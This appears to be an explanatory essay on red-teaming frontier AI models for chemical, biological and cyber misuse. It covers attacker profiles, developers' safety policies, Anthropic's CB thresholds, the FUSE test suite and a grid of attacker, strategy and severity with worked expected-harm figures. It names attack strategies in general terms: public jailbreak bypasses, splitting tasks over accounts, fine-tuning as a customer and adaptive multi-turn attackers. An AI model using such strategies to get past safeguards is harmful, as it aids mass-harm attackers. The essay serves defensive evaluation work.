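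The attacker's profile determines much of the test. If the attacker can alter a model's parameters, testers should retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the attacker already knows some of the steps, testers can supply those steps as hints, so that the model doesn't fail at something the attacker could do alone. Simulating a well-funded attacker requires a larger computing budget. Zhang cites AISI's finding that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they are allowed to generate more text, so tests with small budgets underestimate such attackers.

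Medical researchers often publish their analysis plans before a trial, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Zhang wants AI developers to do the same by putting attacker profiles in their safety policies and explaining how every test of each new model matched them. An independent auditor would check both and keep a public register of the tiers that tests have covered.

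Such a register would help outsiders notice a missing attacker without seeing any dangerous questions. But it could also encourage box-ticking, because five profiles are enough to cover all 29 tiers if the first uses the lowest tier in every row, the next uses the second-lowest, and so on. These five profiles would leave out most of the 12,500 possible combinations, including uneven ones like the expert with no money. The register should therefore list whole profiles.

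### What developers say about attackers

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. Magic, an AI coding company, gave one of the more detailed descriptions. Its attacker is a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack on critical infrastructure. Microsoft defines an expert as someone with a PhD in a related field. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without giving amounts. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish open-weight models, have largely not published such descriptions, although they can't withdraw a model if they have misjudged the attacker.

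Several of the same policies promise realistic tests. Outsiders can't check that promise without knowing which attacker the test is meant to simulate. A budget of five attempts per question may be realistic for a bored teenager and far too small for a funded group.

Other parts of these policies are just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. The scores reflect what the companies promised in writing in 2025, which may differ from what they do, and some policies have since changed.

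### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological threat. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy, a model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which only more capable attackers could develop.

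In 2024, Anthropic justified an earlier version of the first threshold by arguing that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage. CB-1 is therefore largely about how many attackers there are, while CB-2 is more about how much harm a capable group could do. This makes the laboratory trial with 153 novices relevant mainly to CB-1.

Until May 2026, CB-2 referred to help for attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the test is now whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. On ConductAtlas's description, though, the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team months of work without replacing a world-leading specialist. The new wording also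 describes an ability rather than an attacker, so a developer applying it would still need to specify who is using the model.

Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version since February. Because the policy changes so often, a statement that a model is below CB-2 means little unless it includes the policy version.

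Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*. The model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. In February 2026 Anthropic had said it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes the company's warning that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next threshold. A suite therefore needs a "can't tell" category, because a developer who could report only "crossed" or "not crossed" would be tempted to report an unclear result as "not crossed".

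### FUSE, a suite built from modules

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite that uses the same procedure for every subject. To add a subject, testers supply a module containing multiple-choice questions, scenarios for attacks over several messages, open-ended harmful requests, and rules for scoring the answers. The main module covers chemistry and biology, and a small pilot covers cybersecurity.

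Jin and colleagues specify an attacker who has a general scientific education but no special expertise or laboratory, and who can query a commercial model repeatedly. They exclude poisoned training data, attacks through connected tools, images, long-running autonomous agents and anything that happens after the model answers. Readers can therefore see that the suite covers subjects where misuse could do severe harm, but not the most capable attackers.

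The suite measures three things. "Knowledge" is the score on the multiple-choice questions, adjusted for difficulty. "Defence" is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model resists an automated attacker that adapts to its replies over five rounds. "Harm" combines how often the model complies with harmful requests and how usable its answers are. Jin and colleagues report the three side by side and never add them up, because they have different units.

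Their test of twelve commercial models supports this choice. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost equal in knowledge but 29.7 points apart in defence. Even within the harm measure, a combined figure can hide a difference:

expected harm = share of requests answered × average severity of the answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request, and its answers had an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 89.5% of the requests, and its answers had an average severity of 77.1. The expected harm is about 69 for both, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused more often and gave more usable answers when it complied.

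These figures can't represent a catastrophe, because the severity scale ends at 100. An answer at textbook level on all four components of the scale gets 40 points, and a fully operational one gets 100. The operational answer therefore counts as 2.5 times as severe, while the real consequences could differ by a factor of millions. Jin and colleagues say that they measure expected harm in scoring points and that it isn't a calibrated estimate of real harm.

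The automated scoring was also least reliable for the worst failures. Three experts checked 50 of the defence conversations, and the AI judge's scores were on average 23.8 points more favourable than theirs. The median difference was 3.5 points for conversations that most experts considered safe, but 46 for the unsafe ones. The judge ranked conversations in roughly the same order as the experts, so its scores can help compare models, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a severe attack had failed.

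Another problem was how to score empty replies. Claude Opus 4.5 returned them in 78.5% of the conversation turns, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked the answer. Its defence score is 99.6 if empty replies count as refusals, but 28.8 if scenarios with only empty replies count as zero. Reporting both scores, as Jin and colleagues do, is sensible because nobody knows what the model would have written if an attacker had got past the filter.

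The paper also has a table of 18 classes of chemical and biological capability, with a dash wherever a part of the suite has no tests. Only seven classes have questions, attack scenarios and harmful requests. The chemical safety class supplies 71 of the 200 harmful requests but has no attack scenarios. The average scores don't show these gaps, so the table is one of the most useful parts of the paper.

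### A grid of attackers, strategies and severity

FUSE varies the subject but keeps the attacker fixed. To cover both kinds of attacker, testers also have to vary who attacks and how. They can do this with a grid in which each cell combines an attacker, a strategy and a level of severity. Severity needs its own dimension because an attacker can use the same strategy for petty fraud or mass killing.

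*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) similarly rates how easy each path of attack on a medical assistant is, and separately assesses impact according to the attacker's final goal. Many paths passed through the same few weak points, so testing one of those points may provide information about several cells. But an easy path isn't necessarily common, because few people may want to take it.

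Suppose the developer of a closed model distinguishes four attackers, five strategies and three levels of severity, which gives 60 cells. Six of them might look like this:

| Attacker and budget | Strategy | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one evening, $20 | Asks directly | Limited | Tested with 5,000 prompts |
| One person, one evening, $20 | Copies a public bypass | Catastrophic | Tested with 500 prompts |
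| Five criminals, one week, $100,000 | Splits the task over many accounts | Serious | Tested in 200 sessions |
| Six specialists, nine months, $500,000 | Splits the task over many accounts | Catastrophic | Partly tested in 20 shortened campaigns |
| Six specialists, nine months, $500,000 | Fine-tunes the model as a customer | Catastrophic | Untested |
| A state service with an insider | Steals the model | Catastrophic | Excluded; a named government agency is responsible |

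**Choosing combinations to test.** The developer first removes combinations that the attacker couldn't carry out, and records why. It always keeps the most frequent and the most dangerous of those that remain. It can then leave out tests whose results it can infer from others. If one person with a copied bypass gets catastrophic help, six specialists could get it the same way. If the specialists fail with a strategy, one person using the same strategy will probably fail too, though this inference is weaker because amateurs can use tools that specialists publish later. Any remaining test can wait if its result couldn't affect the release decision or the safeguards.

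**Setting budgets.** Six people working 20 days a month for nine months put in 1,080 person-days. A shortened campaign of 54 person-days is 5% of that effort, so the testers' 20 campaigns take as much work as one real one. Testers should record how many campaigns have succeeded at several points, for example after 10, 25 and 54 person-days. If the success rate is still rising at the end, it is a lower bound on what the real group would achieve. If it levelled off early, extra time would probably help the attacker less.

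The developer must never count an untested cell as a zero. It should also label each cell as tested, partly tested, inferred or excluded, and give a reason for each exclusion. Replies blocked by a filter need their own label, as Claude's silences show.

**Refreshing tests.** The developer should review the grid when there is a new model, tool or safeguard, when misuse reports describe a new strategy, and when a stronger open-weight model appears. Testers should also reserve some time for strategies that aren't in the grid, since most developers' policies barely mention unknown risks. When a strategy spreads from state groups to ordinary criminals, as automated hacking did after GTG-1002, the developer should add cells for the weaker attackers and raise its estimate of how often those attackers will try it.

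New questions make it harder to compare scores over time. Jin and colleagues propose keeping a fixed set of "anchor" questions in every version. Suppose last year's model answered 60% of the harmful questions in the old test and 60% of the anchor questions, while this year's model answers 50% of the harmful questions in the new test and 70% of the anchor questions. The overall score fell because the new test is harder to get answers from, not because the newer model is safer. Jin and colleagues have tried this only on artificial data. Testers would also have to keep the anchor questions private, because they would be useless for comparison if a developer trained its model to refuse them.

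### One example, three results

The next table gives invented figures for three cells in the grid. Harm is in arbitrary units, where a successful petty fraud counts as one unit. The specialists make 0.1 attempts a year, or one campaign every ten years.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person asking directly | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 50 | 50 |
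| Five criminals | 500 | 10% | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Six specialists | 0.1 | 40% | 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 40,000 |

Expected harm is attempts × success rate × harm per success, which totals 41,050 units for the three attackers. About 100 of the 10,500 attempts succeed, a mean success rate of about 1%, while the highest success rate is 40%. The specialists account for almost none of the successes but 97% of the expected harm.

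That 97% depends heavily on a guess about how often the specialists attack. If they attack once in 1,000 years instead of once in ten, their expected harm falls from 40,000 to 400 units, which is 28% of the new total of 1,450. The model is as vulnerable as before, and the mean and highest success rates barely change.

The same guess can determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model does worse than the first against the common attackers, who succeed 1% and 20% of the time, but better against the specialists, who succeed 10% of the time. The attackers' mean success rate against it is about 1.9%, twice the rate against the first model. With one specialist campaign every ten years, its expected harm is 12,100 units, less than a third of the first model's. With one every 1,000 years, its expected harm is 2,200 units, compared with 1,450 for the first model. Expected harm is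 equal at about one campaign every 286 years, and testing the models cannot show whether campaigns are more or less frequent than that.

A developer should therefore report three results separately. For the first model, they would be:

- **Common-case rate:** 0.5% of direct requests succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.7% from 5,000 prompts.
- **Worst tested case:** the specialists succeed in 8 of 20 shortened campaigns, or 40%, with an interval of 19% to 64%, at 5% of their assumed effort.
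- **Expected harm:** about 41,000 units a year, with a plausible range from 1,200 to 65,000.

The low end of that range assumes one campaign in 1,000 years and a 19% success rate, and the high end assumes one in ten years and 64%. Most of the range comes from the frequency, which varies by a factor of 100, while the success rate varies by a factor of about three. Running more test campaigns would therefore do little to narrow the range. Including uncertainty about the harm per success would widen it.

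Expected harm is also a poor guide to the harm in any one year. Even with one campaign every ten years, there is a 96% chance that no specialist succeeds in a given year, and harm in such a year would be about 1,050 units. A developer could see several years without a specialist success and wrongly conclude that its estimate was too high. Reporting the chance of a severe success as well would help. Here, that chance is about 4% in one year and 33% over ten.

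"Worst tested case" should mean the highest success rate within the most severe level that the suite tests. If it meant the highest success rate anywhere in the grid, a bypass that worked 90% of the time for petty fraud would displace the specialists' 40%.

Within a cell of the grid, testers can average repeated attempts with the same strategy. When one attacker can choose among several strategies for the same harm, testers should use the highest success rate, as with GPT-5 on BSD. They can add expected harms across attackers and levels of severity, provided they show the range, but they shouldn't average success rates across levels of severity.

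The release decision should also set separate limits for the common case and the worst case. A developer might require a common-case rate below 1% and a worst tested case below 5%. The first model would meet the common-case limit but not the worst-case one, and handling petty fraud better could not make up for that. Expected harm is more useful for deciding which safeguard to improve next, since even a rough estimate can show that one cell matters far more than another.

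### Can a suite afford to test the worst case?

Critics can object that there is no end to the worst cases someone could invent. Adding up expected harm makes this problem worse. Imagine a fourth attacker who appears once in a million years and does a trillion units of harm. At the same 40% success rate, this attacker would add 400,000 units of expected harm, almost ten times the total for the other three. The developer would then base its spending on whichever invented figure was largest.

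A limit on feasibility, like the one in a nuclear design basis threat, excludes attackers with impossible resources. Anyone who proposes a new severe cell should have to supply a full profile and a plausible path to the harm. If nobody can defend a rough range for the frequency, the developer can list the case as a scenario and leave it out of the total. These rules won't settle every dispute. A developer has an interest in calling expensive attackers implausible, so people who aren't responsible for the release date or the safety budget should write the profiles.

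A second difficulty is that the highest measured success rate tends to overstate the true rate. Suppose ten strategies each work 20% of the time, and testers try each one 20 times. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 34% on average, just by chance. With 200 attempts each, it will still be about 24%. Testers can correct this by retesting the top-scoring strategy and reporting only the second result, which would average 20%.

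Maxima also grow because a longer search finds better attacks, and retesting doesn't correct for this. A developer that tries 100 strategies will usually report a worse maximum than one that tries five, even if its model is safer. This penalises careful testing, so developers should report how many strategies they tried and how much effort they put in. Anyone comparing two models should use the same strategies and the same amount of effort for both. A regulator could also set a minimum effort, so that a developer couldn't improve its score by searching less.

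Cost is the most practical objection. If a shortened campaign costs $50,000, the 20 in the example cost $1 million, while 5,000 stored prompts at $1 each cost $5,000. Dropping the stored prompts would save only a tenth of the cost of one campaign, so a developer that can pay for the campaigns has little reason to skip the prompts. It is harder to decide whether a small developer should pay for the campaigns at all.

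A developer can often use cheaper tests to decide whether a full campaign by specialists is worth running. Testers can begin with public bypasses. If these already get the model to help with catastrophic harm, as they did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the developer has a problem to fix before it hires six specialists. Testers can also check the margin of safety with a helpful-only version, and if it is wide, the full campaign can wait for a more capable model. The campaign is most worthwhile when the model is capable enough to be dangerous and its safeguards withstand the public bypasses, because the cheaper tests then can't show whether a skilled group would succeed.
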